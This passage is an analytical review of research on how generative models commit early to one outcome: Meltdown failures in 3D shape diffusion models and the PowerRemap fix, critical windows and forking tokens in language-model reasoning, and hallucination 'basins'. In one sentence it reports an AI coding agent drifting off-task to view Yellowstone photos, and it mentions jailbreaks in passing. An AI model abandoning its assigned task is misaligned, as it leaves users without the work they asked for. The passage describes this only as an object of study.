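Plattner and colleagues next looked for Meltdown on real objects that neither model had seen in training. For each object, an automated search tried to find a small shift of the points along the surface that would break up the output. With WaLa, the search succeeded for 926 of the 1,030 household items in the Google Scanned Objects collection (89.9%) and 352 of the 381 jet-engine brackets in the SimJEB collection (92.4%). With Make-A-Shape, which they tested on smaller selections, it succeeded for all 130 household items and all 30 brackets.

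These percentages are shares of objects, and the share of inputs that fail could be far lower. An object counts as a failure if the search finds one bad arrangement of points, even if almost every other arrangement works. If one arrangement in a thousand failed for each object, a search that tried 3,000 at random would find a failure for about 95% of objects. Estimating the failure rate in ordinary use would require sampling points the way a real scanner does and counting the broken surfaces.

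Plattner and colleagues also repeated the search on one bracket ten times at each of several point densities, and found Meltdown mostly when the points were sparse. Their sphere test of Make-A-Shape used 1,200 points, whereas Hui and colleagues had trained the model on 25,000 points per shape. Sparse input made that model less accurate even without a search for failures. The overlap between generated and true shapes (shared volume divided by combined volume) fell from 0.85 with 25,000 points to 0.83 with 5,000 and 0.76 with 2,500. The results for Make-A-Shape are therefore evidence about inputs much sparser than its training data.

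### From uneven points to a broken surface

The first link in the causal chain is how evenly the points cover the surface. Plattner and colleagues measured this with the Riesz energy, which adds up, over all pairs of points, one divided by the squared distance between them:

E = Σ 1 / |pᵢ − pⱼ|²

Pairs of points that are very close together contribute most, so crowding raises the energy. The excess is E/E₀ − 1, where E₀ is the energy of the even arrangement. The researchers created 1,437 arrangements of 400, 500 or 600 points, disturbed in different patterns and by different amounts, and ran the model on each with five starting noises. With 400 points, none of the 675 runs with an excess below 0.01 broke up, and 762 of the 765 runs with an excess above 0.20 did. At an excess of about 0.07, half the runs broke up.

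If 400 points are placed on a sphere independently at random, some pairs land very close together, and the energy is typically about twice that of the even arrangement, an excess of around 1, which is far beyond the threshold. WaLa would then fail on most spheres sampled at random with so few points. It is unknown whether the same is true of other shapes, or of the patterns in which real scanners place their points.

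The encoder passes this unevenness on. With 400 points, its output differed from the output for the even arrangement by an average of 31% when the surface broke up and 13% when it stayed whole. When a failing arrangement was compared with an intact one, the failing one had the higher energy excess in 98 to 99.5% of cases and the larger change in encoder output in 97 to 98%. The encoder therefore neither creates the problem nor removes it. Its output encodes more than a single number for unevenness, since a linear fit could not recover the energy excess from it but a simple classifier could still predict failure.

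Plattner and colleagues used activation patching, a method more common in research on language models, to find where the difference takes effect in the denoising network. They ran WaLa on the even points and stored 19 activations from each of the 32 blocks at each of the 8 steps. They then ran it on the uneven points 4,864 times, each time replacing one activation with its stored counterpart. They did this for each of three starting noises.

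Replacing a cross-attention output restored the sphere in only one case in the scan, in block 4 (counting from 0) at the first denoising step. Replacing a self-attention output never helped. In seven other combinations of block and step, a replacement in the block's small feed-forward network made the surface whole again, but the spheres were less regular. At the first step, replacing the state at the start of blocks 0 to 3 had no effect, because the later blocks still used the uneven points. From block 5 on, a replacement worked only if it covered the whole residual stream, the running sum that carries the network's state from block to block.

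Plattner and colleagues also ran the reverse test, putting activations from a failing run into a healthy one. The cross-attention output from the failing run never broke the sphere, at any block or step, but replacing the entire residual stream just after block 4 at the first step did. The bad cross-attention output is therefore not enough to cause the failure by itself, so the earlier result may not locate the cause as precisely as it seems to.

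Plattner and colleagues attribute this to the rest of the run, which still uses the even points and can pull the state back. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same remaining steps fail to pull it back when the residual stream after block 4 comes from the failing run. The results fit a simpler rule, in which the sphere breaks only if the state entering block 4 and the cross-attention output added to it are both bad. Correcting either one saves the sphere, and supplying only one bad part does no lasting harm. This would happen if each part pushes the state towards a boundary but neither push is large enough on its own to cross it.

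### The direction of the change matters

Replacing an activation changes it a lot, so the repair might work only because it disturbs the network. Plattner and colleagues tested this with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a direction and a strength. They applied it to the difference between the cross-attention outputs for the uneven and even points, then removed the strongest directions from the failing runs. Removing 5 directions repaired none of 100 runs, removing 10 repaired 76, and removing 20 repaired all of them.

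They then tried other changes of the same overall size, altering randomly chosen directions, shrinking the whole output evenly, or adding random noise. None of these 2,800 runs produced a whole sphere.

The controls are convincing on this point, with two reservations. First, removing the strongest directions of the difference mostly restores the healthy output, so the repair's success is less surprising than the failure of the alternatives. Second, size does matter at the extreme, since shrinking the cross-attention output evenly all the way to zero also keeps the sphere in WaLa in one piece. The model can do without this output because 31 other cross-attention outputs and 32 further adjustments bring in information about the points.

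Make-A-Shape has only 8 cross-attention layers and less redundancy. At the midpoint of its sweep, 25 of 100 untreated runs produced a whole sphere. This rose to 99 when Plattner and colleagues kept only the 5 or 10 strongest directions of the output in block 4 at the first step. When they instead removed the strongest directions or the entire output, at most 8 runs produced a whole sphere. In this model, the disturbance that leads to failure is in the weak directions, while the strong ones carry necessary information.

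### A warning signal that is not the cause

One property of the critical cross-attention output rises smoothly along the sweep, while the number of pieces jumps. This is its spectral entropy, which measures how widely the strength of a matrix is spread over its directions:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

For example, if a matrix has two singular values, 2 and 1, their squares are 4 and 1, so the shares p are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. If the singular values were equal, the shares would be 0.5 each and the entropy would be 0.69, the maximum for two directions. If one were zero, the entropy would be zero.

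An observer could measure this entropy after the fifth of 32 blocks in the first of 8 steps, when WaLa has done about 2% of its denoising work. Plattner and colleagues saw similar behaviour on a range of household items and brackets. However, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest showed no apparent relation to Meltdown.

The same controls show that the entropy does not cause the failure. The table gives the results for WaLa at ρ = 0.4. Treatments that involve a number of directions use 20.

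| Treatment of the cross-attention output | Whole spheres | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.639 |
| Remove the strongest directions of the difference from the healthy output | 100% | 1.613 |
| Shrink the whole output evenly, by the same amount | 0% | 1.639 |
| Change random directions, by the same amount | 0% | 1.779 |
| Add random noise, by the same amount | 0% | 1.884 |
| Keep only the output's own strongest directions | 0% | 1.582 |

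The successful treatment lowers the entropy by only 0.026. Keeping the output's own strongest directions lowers it by more than twice as much but prevents no output from breaking into pieces. The entropy can therefore help predict a break, but lowering the entropy does not by itself prevent one.

The entropy has not yet been tested as an alarm for failures. A test would have to fix a threshold in advance and count missed failures and false alarms on new objects. When the input is near the boundary, the outcome also depends on the starting noise, so a signal that mainly reflects the input can at best give a probability of failure there. On the sphere, the energy of the input points already predicts most failures before the model runs. But that energy has to be compared with the energy of an even arrangement on the same surface, which a user reconstructing an unknown surface does not have.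 The entropy needs no such comparison, so it might be more useful.

### PowerRemap

Plattner and colleagues designed a repair, PowerRemap, to lower the spectral entropy. It changes only the cross-attention output in block 4 at the first step, and replaces each singular value σ by

σ′ = σ_max · (σ / σ_max)^γ

where σ_max is the largest singular value and γ is a strength above 1. The largest value stays the same and all smaller ones shrink. For the matrix with singular values 2 and 1, γ = 2 turns the smaller one into 0.5 and lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.22. The method needs no healthy run to copy from, so it can work on a new object.

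| Model and objects | Failures found | Made whole by PowerRemap | Strength γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaLa, household items | 926 | 910 (98.3%) | 100 for all |
| WaLa, brackets | 352 | 344 (97.7%) | 100 for all |
| Make-A-Shape, household items | 130 | 110 (84.6%) | Best of ten values for each object |
| Make-A-Shape, brackets | 30 | 25 (83.3%) | Best of ten values for each object |

The rates for the two models are not comparable. For Make-A-Shape, Plattner and colleagues tried ten strengths between 1.05 and 2 on every object and counted a success if any of them worked. A user could do the same, since the number of pieces is visible in the output, but only for an object known to be in one piece. Ten attempts also make a success by chance more likely. If each had an independent 17% probability of success, 84% of objects would have at least one, though the attempts are not independent. The median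 strength that worked was 1.10 for household items and 1.05 for brackets, both very slight changes. A fairer comparison would try ten equally small random changes on the same objects.

It is not clear why PowerRemap works in WaLa. At γ = 100, it shrinks a singular value at 95% of the largest to 0.6% of the largest, so little more than one direction survives unless several values are almost tied for largest. This comes close to deleting the output, which also makes the sphere whole. PowerRemap should also be nearly identical to keeping only the strongest direction, but the two gave surfaces of different quality. When Plattner and colleagues kept only the strongest direction, the average distance between the result and an ideal sphere was 0.0996. After PowerRemap it was 0.0887, the same as when they removed the harmful part of the difference. They leave open which geometric features the strongest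 direction carries.

To check whether it matters where PowerRemap is applied, the researchers applied it to each of 512 cross-attention and feed-forward outputs, one at a time. Only four gave an acceptable sphere. Three of these were at the first step, in block 4 or earlier, and their spheres matched the quality of a healthy run. The fourth was at the last step and gave a rougher surface.

Any loss of shape quality from PowerRemap is largely unmeasured outside the sphere. The rates for household items and brackets measure only how often the output is connected, and a connected bracket can still have a filled hole or a missing arm. Plattner and colleagues also applied PowerRemap to a bracket that WaLa had reconstructed in one piece, using ten starting noises and four strengths. The bracket stayed in one piece every time, but the test covered only one object and did not check for finer errors.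 A useful next step would be to compare each repaired object with its original, which is a scan for the household items and a computer-aided design model for the brackets.

Plattner and colleagues tried three simpler repairs on the sphere: using a standard smoothing method to even out the points, adding noise at each of the eight steps, and restarting with 24 different starting noises. None of these produced a whole sphere, while PowerRemap did with all six starting noises they tested. This result may not apply to other point sets, because the one they used was probably far from the boundary between the two kinds of output.

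### How strong is the evidence for a bifurcation?

Plattner and colleagues attribute Meltdown to symmetry breaking in the reverse diffusion process. Their evidence includes the mixed outcomes at intermediate positions of the sweep. They also followed 1,000 runs at ρ = 0.4, which stayed close together at first but soon separated into two groups. For pairs of runs with different outcomes, they computed the landscape along a curve between the two runs. It had one valley at the start and two later.

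This is good evidence that WaLa has two separate kinds of output for the same points, and that the kind it produces is determined early in a run. The patching results independently support this, because replacing the residual stream after block 4 at the first step determines the outcome in both directions, whichever points the model uses afterwards. Meltdown also occurs in Make-A-Shape with 100 steps, and with samplers that add fresh noise at each step, so WaLa's eight coarse steps cannot be the only cause.

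The evidence that the jump along the sweep is itself a bifurcation is weaker. The two valleys are limited evidence, because any generator with two well-separated outputs will have a valley around each of them by the end of the run. The theory also describes what happens as the noise level falls with the input held fixed. To apply it to moving points, Plattner and colleagues argue that a small change in the points acts like a small change in the starting noise. This is plausible, but their argument is only qualitative, and they did not measure how quickly two neighbouring runs separate near the boundary.

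The results at ρ = 0.4 differ between experiments, probably because the experiments used different point arrangements. The set of 1,000 runs produced both kinds of sphere, as one would expect near a boundary, but all 100 untreated runs in the experiments on the direction of the change fragmented. For random shifts of the size described above, a rough calculation gives an energy excess of about 0.07 at ρ = 0.4, the level at which half the runs should fail. But the arrangement in the tests of simpler repairs had a reported excess of about 1.1, which is typical of completely random points. The spheres in those tests broke into 145 pieces on average, almost the same as the 144 in the direction experiments.

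If so, many of the repair and control experiments took place deep inside the fragmented region. This makes PowerRemap's success more impressive, since it had to move the run a long way. It also makes the failure of new starting noises unsurprising, although trying a new noise should often work near the boundary, where both outcomes occur.

A steep response with a basin boundary that shifts as the points move would explain all of these findings. For a fixed starting noise, the output changes abruptly when the boundary passes over that noise, even if no resting state appears or vanishes. Averaged over many noises, the change is gradual, as Plattner and colleagues observed. One could test this directly by repeating the sweep in much finer steps with one starting noise and measuring how the distance between neighbouring runs grows from one denoising step to the next.

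### When the main subject vanishes from an image

Text-to-image models can also leave out the main subject of an image after a small change in the prompt. In an early example, *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023), Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues searched automatically for natural-sounding prompts that caused such omissions. With the prompt "A photo of a cat tracking bears", 96% of the images contained no cat. They report similar omissions with certain adjectives and other actions, in models such as GLIDE, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and DeepFloyd. Image classifiers flagged the missing subjects, and people then checked the results. More than 80% of the failures were real errors by the image model rather than classifier mistakes.

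Unlike the 90 to 100% in the Meltdown search, the 96% is the share of random starting noises that failed for one prompt, so it estimates how often a user of that model would get a bad image from that exact wording. A search selected the prompt, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common such prompts are. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the figure may not apply to current image generators.

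Liu and colleagues also found that, for the plain prompt "A photo of a cat", some starting noises led to natural-looking pictures of a suitable background with no cat. As in Meltdown, the input and the starting noise together determine whether the main content appears.

The cause is harder to isolate than in the sphere experiment. Liu and colleagues attribute the missing cat to the word "tracking", but the longer prompt also adds bears, and image models of that period often left out one of two requested objects. Replacing "tracking" with other verbs while keeping the bears would distinguish between the two explanations. But prompts change by whole words, so comparing two of them cannot show how close the model already was to omitting the cat.

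## Single tokens that decide the rest of an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so an experimenter can look for the place where the answer changes. The experimenter cuts a finished text at some point, has the model complete it again many times, and counts how often the new versions keep a chosen feature. For example, if the experimenter keeps only the opening of a story about a cat, some of the new versions may be about a dog, but if the kept part already mentions the cat, nearly all of them will be about a cat. A critical window is a short stretch of the generation process that determines such a feature.

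### A theorem about cutting and rewriting

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) builds a general theory of critical windows around this experiment. It treats the model's outputs as a mixture of several kinds of text. The theory applies to any generator that reverses a gradual loss of information. Language models reverse the removal of tokens from the end of a text, and diffusion models reverse the addition of noise, so the theory also covers speciation.

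The theorem uses the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let A be a narrow group of texts, such as cat stories, B a wider group that contains A, such as all animal stories, and C everything else. Remove the last t tokens from every text and write A_t, B_t and C_t for the distributions of what remains. Suppose that

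TV(A_t, B_t) ≤ ε and TV(B_t, C_t) ≥ 1 − ε²

In words, the openings of cat stories look like those of animal stories in general, and hardly overlap with the openings of other texts. Now take texts from A, remove the last t tokens and let the model complete them. The distribution R of the results satisfies

TV(R, B) ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the total share of C divided by that of B. The rewritten texts are therefore spread almost exactly like animal stories in general. They are no longer specifically about cats, but they are still about animals.

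The proof first compares what the model writes after openings from A with what it writes after openings from B. The openings differ by at most ε, and running the same random procedure on both cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the outputs also differ by at most ε. The proof then compares rewritten texts from B with B itself. These can differ only if the model continues an opening from B as a text from C. Bayes' rule gives the probability of this for each opening. This probability is small on average because B_t and C_t barely overlap, and it contributes at most ε · max(1, W)/√2. Adding the two differences gives the bound.

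Suppose a model writes cat stories 30% of the time, dog stories 30% and recipes 40%. Every story begins with "Once upon a time, a girl had a" and then names the animal. One recipe in 10,000 begins with the same words. If the cut comes just before the animal, the openings of cat and dog stories are identical and TV(B_t, C_t) is 0.9999, so ε is 0.01. W is 0.67, and the bound is about 0.017. The rewritten texts therefore differ from an even mix of cat and dog stories by at most 1.7 percentage points. By Bayes' rule, the exact difference is about 0.007 points. If the cut comes one token later, after "cat", nearly every new version is about a cat, so this critical window is one token wide.

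Windows can also be much wider. Suppose the stories never name the animal but contain hints, and each hint points to a cat with probability 80% in a cat story and 20% in a dog story. The share of rewritten cat stories that are still about a cat then rises gradually.

| Hints left after the cut | Still about a cat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 97% |

In a similar example, Li and colleagues treat solving a mathematics problem as a random walk. A strong solver steps towards the right answer with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The number of steps needed to tell the two solvers apart is proportional to 1/Δ² and does not depend on the length of the text. It is about 500 when Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. That is a narrow window in a text of 100,000 steps, but no single step decides the outcome.

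The theorem assumes nothing about how the network works internally. Commitment happens in it only because the text so far is evidence about what will follow, so a sudden commitment alone is not evidence of a bifurcation or an attractor inside the model. The theorem's generality limits its use for forecasting, because calculating where the window is requires knowing the distributions of the different kinds of text. There may also be no cut that satisfies both conditions, in which case the theorem gives no information.

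Li and colleagues also apply the idea to safety failures. One of their examples is an AI agent from Anthropic that switched from coding to looking at pictures of Yellowstone National Park. In their account, normal and unwanted behaviour start with the same text, then diverge within a few tokens. Training on examples that recover from a bad start makes the two kinds of text overlap again, which would explain why it helps against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

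### Three models on seven benchmarks

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues checked whether windows appear where the theory predicts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, filled in five blanks, choosing between two given words for each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". Over 10,000 generations, the probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where each answer appeared in the text. This confirms the theory in the easiest case, where the answer is a visible word.

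They then tested Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. They cut each answer off at a series of points, had the model complete it 100 times from each point and recorded how often it reached its original final answer. They counted a critical window whenever this share rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, 42.2% of Llama's answers, 30.2% of Phi's and 16.6% of Qwen's had such a window. Neighbouring cuts are a fixed fraction of the answer apart, so these windows can contain many tokens.

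Answers with a critical window were less accurate than answers without one in every case. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 42 | 36 | 3 |
| ARC Challenge | 53 | 50 | 38 |
| ARC Easy | 73 | 28 | 40 |
| LogiQA | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| MATH | 41 | 36 | 46 |
| MMLU | 45 | 38 | 26 |
| TruthfulQA | 44 | 42 | 55 |

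Part of this difference follows from the definition of a critical window, so it doesn't by itself show that the windows cause mistakes. The share can rise by more than 50 points only if it was below 50% before, when the model must have been more likely to end with some other answer. A question that the model always answers the same way can't produce a window, and models tend to be right more often on such questions. A fairer comparison would match questions by how often the model gives the same answer when rerun from the start.

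### Resampling at every token

Testing whether a single token can have this effect requires resampling at every position. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They chose 30 questions from each of seven tasks and generated one base text for each question. At every position in the text, they took up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation, which gave a distribution of final answers at every token of the base text.

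To detect sudden changes, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far the distribution at each token was from the one at the start. They then fitted straight line segments to these distances, with possible breaks between them, and compared the fit with that of a single line. They counted a change point if the data favoured at least one break by a factor of more than nine.

| Task | Texts with a change point | Average survival at the end |
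|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (grade-school mathematics) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

In one HotpotQA text, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. At that point the model had to name an actress and wrote "Mia", and the distribution of final answers collapsed onto the wrong one, Mia Sara. A forking token like this is expected, because the answer depends on the fact it states. Others were more surprising, such as one in a problem about electricity use, where the most likely answer changed depending on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unimportant detail.

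The survival figures concern tokens that the model could have chosen but did not. For each position, Bigelow and colleagues added up the probabilities of all alternatives that would have moved the distribution of answers by more than 0.6 in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. With two possible answers, this means a shift of about 42 percentage points from one to the other. Survival is the chance of avoiding all such alternatives along the base text. (The formula printed in the paper would make survival rise along the text, but the falling curves match the usual product of the chances of surviving each token.)

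The low survival figures probably overstate how fragile the answers are. On CoinFlip, survival averaged only 0.20 even though no text had a change point. Each comparison uses 30 continuations per alternative, and false detections add up over a whole text. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted the sampled continuations by their probability. Sampling already favours probable continuations, so this appears to count probability twice, and a few of the 30 may dominate the result.

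The method is also affordable for research but too expensive for checking every answer of a deployed model. One base text took about a million tokens, or $2 at the prices of the time, and the whole study cost about $500.

### A token's probability limits its influence

A simple identity shows which tokens can be decisive at all. Let q be the probability that the model gave to the token it chose. Before the choice, the chance of any final outcome is a weighted average over the possible next tokens:

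P(before) = q · P(after) + (1 − q) · P(other tokens)

It follows that

|P(after) − P(before)| ≤ 1 − q

A token can decide the rest of an answer only if the model was uncertain about it. Choosing a token with a probability of 99% can change the chance of a right answer, or of any other outcome, by at most one percentage point. In one physics question from Bigelow and colleagues, the model gave the first digit of its answer, 9, a probability of 54%, so choosing it could change the chance of any outcome by at most 46 points.

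An uncertain token does not always affect the rest of the answer, because the model may be choosing between two ways of saying the same thing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) reports that methods that look only for uncertain tokens often flag harmless choices, such as "company" or "company's". Token probabilities can therefore rule out most positions with little compute, but only resampling can show which of the remaining positions change the rest of the answer.

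The identity also helps in judging newer results. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for tokens at which the chance of a correct answer drops sharply. They tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on 230 mathematics problems, generating 64 continuations from each position they evaluated. The computation took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors. A token counted as a cliff if the drop exceeded

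0.1 + 1.645 · SE

where SE is the standard error of the estimated drop. They found 709 cliffs in 358 of the 1,610 texts.

Ko and colleagues then took the wrong answers that contained a cliff and restarted them either just before or just after the first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school math problems, 60% of single attempts succeeded without the token and 23% with it. These continuations had played no part in finding the cliffs, so the difference is good evidence that some individual tokens make failure much more likely. Still, 32.4% of the texts with at least one cliff reached the right answer, for example because the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

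The number of cliffs is less reliable. If the true chance of success stays at 50%, sampling noise alone produces a drop large enough to count as a cliff about once every 300 tokens. Ko and colleagues classify cliffs by how certain the model was, and their "deterministic cliffs" are tokens with a probability above 99%. By the identity, such a token cannot lower the chance of success by more than one percentage point, but a drop must be at least 18 points to count as a cliff. If the continuations used the same sampling settings as the original text, these cliffs must be noise.

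Deterministic cliffs make up 9% to 48% of all cliffs, depending on the model, and about 29% overall. Ko and colleagues found that this share is higher in larger models and concluded that errors shift from chance to certainty as models grow. A more likely explanation is that larger models have fewer real cliffs, so false detections make up more of the total. This would also explain why training a model to avoid deterministic cliffs helped least. The count fell from 709 to 202 when Ko and colleagues raised the fixed part of the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2. The higher setting removes almost all the noise, but also some real, smaller drops.

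### Commitment in longer reasoning

Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, so they have more chances to change course. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) applied resampling to three such models on puzzles with several valid solutions. In the median case, the models had to write 40% to 80% of their reasoning, depending on the model and the version of the task, before 90% of the continuations led to the original solution. This share also jumped when a model first tried out a value, with a phrase such as "Suppose E4 = V2". The jump was 11 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 18 for OLMo and 44 for Qwen3-1.7B, measured on 23 or 24 responses each. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMo, the share therefore rose mostly gradually, with one noticeable jump.

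*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that once a model has formed its final answer, the rest of its reasoning has little or no effect on that answer. This later reasoning often includes sentences in which the model appears to doubt or recheck its result, which can mislead readers into thinking the answer is still open.

### Looking for decisive tokens in the activations

Resampling takes a lot of computation, and it would be unnecessary if the model's activations showed how undecided the answer still was. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activation at one token, to predict the distribution of final answers that resampling would give. The probe's average error was 0.11 in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two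 distributions differ, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

Part of this success may come from information in the text so far. To test this, Zur and colleagues trained a second probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, as it read the same text. Its error was higher, at 0.19, so Llama's own activations seem to contain extra information about what Llama will do. However, Llama is also the larger model, and the test covered only ten questions. The held-out test tokens came from the same texts as the training tokens and were often next to them, so the result does not show that a probe would work on a new question.

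In a related experiment, Zur and colleagues added a vector to the activations to steer the model towards a particular answer. In one problem about profit and loss, steering worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, and then almost stopped working. Across the token positions, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the probability the answer already had. This suggests that interventions work best before the answer is settled, as in the experiments on guidance in diffusion models. However, the steering results come from only four questions.

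Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) set probes a harder test in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They took wrong answers from two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and used resampling to find the step at which the chance of recovery fell to 10% or less. Each step was at least 400 tokens long, so the probes had to find a passage rather than a token. The baseline was a rule that ignores the activations and always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the text. This rule does fairly well because the decisive step usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger.

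On 2,289 wrong answers from the smaller model, a probe trained to find the decisive step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs, even though it was given the activations of the whole finished text. The only type of probe tested on the larger model did worse than the rule. An average of five probes beat the rule under one of two training set-ups, so the activations may contain some information about the location. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that their labels are too noisy to show it, because they are based on only 4 to 16 continuations per position.

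Predicting whether an answer is wrong is easier than finding where it went wrong. Given one correct and one wrong answer, an activation probe by Subhnil and colleagues gave the correct one the higher score 81% of the time. But a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 77% to 78%. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) predicted failures from token uncertainty instead of activations. In 14 combinations of model and dataset, including more of the early tokens made failures easier to predict up to a commitment point, and harder after that. This is evidence about when failures happen on average, but it does not identify the decisive token in a particular answer.

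### Do false answers have their own basin?

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argues that a language model's hallucinated answers, which are plausible but false, form an attractor basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The evidence comes from 61 prompts given to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. Some prompts asked for facts, and others contained a false premise or mentioned something that does not exist.

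Akarlar generated 20 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 prompts, which Akarlar calls bifurcating, at least two answers were true and at least two were false. For example, the model continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with "Naypyidaw" and sometimes with the former capital, "Yangon". This mix shows that the model's answers are uncertain, and random sampling would produce it with or without basins.

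Akarlar then compared the next-token distributions of true and false runs. They were identical before the first token, and for 23 of 25 prompts they were clearly different straight after it. Akarlar interprets this as an immediate commitment to one of two basins. But the distributions had to be identical at first, because every run had the same prompt. After the first token, runs with different first tokens have different inputs, so their predictions must differ too. Two true answers that begin with different words would also diverge at once. A useful control would check whether a true and a false answer diverge more than two such true answers do.

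The patching experiment is more informative in principle. For eight of the 27 prompts, Akarlar replaced the activation at one layer, just after the first generated token, with the activation from a run of the opposite kind. Each prompt had three trials, giving 24 for each layer and direction. Activations from a false run turned 87.5% of true runs false at the most effective layer, layer 20. Activations from a true run turned 33.3% of false runs true at the most effective layer, layer 24. The averages over all layers were 68.5% and 16.0%, respectively.

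Choosing the best of 28 layers makes both effects look larger than they are. If every layer had a true repair rate of 16%, at least one would reach 33.3% by chance in about 55% of such experiments. Chance could explain the peak corruption rate of 87.5% about as easily. The results also vary when Akarlar repeats the same treatment. For layer 20 at the first step after the split, the corruption rate is 87.5% in one experiment and 58.3% in another, and the repair rate ranges from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar found that patching four steps in a row raised repair from 12.5% to 33.3% and took this as a sign of a deep basin, but the rise is no larger than the variation between repeats of the single-step patch.

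The control conditions leave the repair effect uncertain as well.

| Treatment of false runs | Became true | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from a true run, same prompt | 33.3% | 24 |
| Activation from a true run, different prompt | 12.5% | 48 |
| Activation from another false run, same prompt | 12.5% | 24 |
| New answer without patching | 10.4% | 48 |

The p-value is 0.025 for the difference from new answers without patching and 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, for the difference from patches with another prompt. The same test gives about 0.17 for the comparison with another false run. None of these values is corrected for the choice among 28 layers, and three trials on the same prompt are not independent.

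All the controls test repair, so the corruption rate has no baseline. The model already favored false answers on these prompts. In the original samples for the 27 prompts, 55% of answers were false and 32% were true. Even on the eight prompts with the fewest true answers, 16% were true, the same as the average repair rate. Much of the apparent asymmetry could therefore come from the model's ordinary preferences. One could test this by continuing some true runs unchanged and patching others with activations from a different true run. If many of these also became false, the corruption rate would be weak evidence for basins.

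Akarlar also used a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict, before the model writes anything, how often it would answer falsely. The predictions had a correlation of r = 0.776 with the actual rates at layer 15, but the probe seems mostly to detect the type of question. Within types, the correlation was −0.05 for prompts about invented things, −0.20 for those with a false premise, and 0.45 for factual questions (p = 0.066). The average rate for each type of question, which uses no activations, correlates with the individual rates at about 0.85.

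The scoring is also a problem, because Akarlar classified answers by searching for particular strings, and many answers matched neither the true nor the false list. For six prompts about numbered US presidents, 2 of the 120 answers counted as true, 9 as false and 109 as neither. These prompts therefore have a low recorded rate of false answers, even though the model was rarely scored as correct. They appear to be the six factual prompts that Akarlar identified, by clustering, as the group with the least hallucination.

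Akarlar acknowledges the small samples and crude scoring, and recommends at least 100 trials per condition with the layers chosen in advance. A replication should also keep the first generated token fixed while changing the activations. If the token alone determines whether the answer is true, the commitment is visible in the text, and explaining it doesn't require a basin inside the network.

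## Plateaus and jumps inside a language model

An experimenter can change a language model's activations by any amount without changing its text. Researchers have done this at two very different scales. At the larger scale, they move an activation all the way from its value in one prompt to its value in another. At the smaller scale, they shift the model's input by around 10⁻¹⁰, where rounding errors dominate. At both scales, the output has long flat stretches separated by narrow jumps, but the causes are different.

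### Blending two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, worked with pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". The most likely next word is "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second. Let A and B be the activations of the two prompts at the last token, after the model's first layer. The researchers ran the first prompt, replaced A with a blend of A and B, and let the remaining layers continue from there. If F(X) is the residual stream after the last layer when the replacement is X, the change in output is

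d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. They computed d for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1 and divided by d(1), so that every curve ends at 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the curve for this pair was flat, rose steeply and then flattened again. The gap between the logits of the two predicted words changed in a similar way, so the jump was a real change in the prediction. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which the output hardly depends on the activation, and that similar prompts share a region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. The researchers suspect that more capable models make different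 predictions even for very similar prompts.

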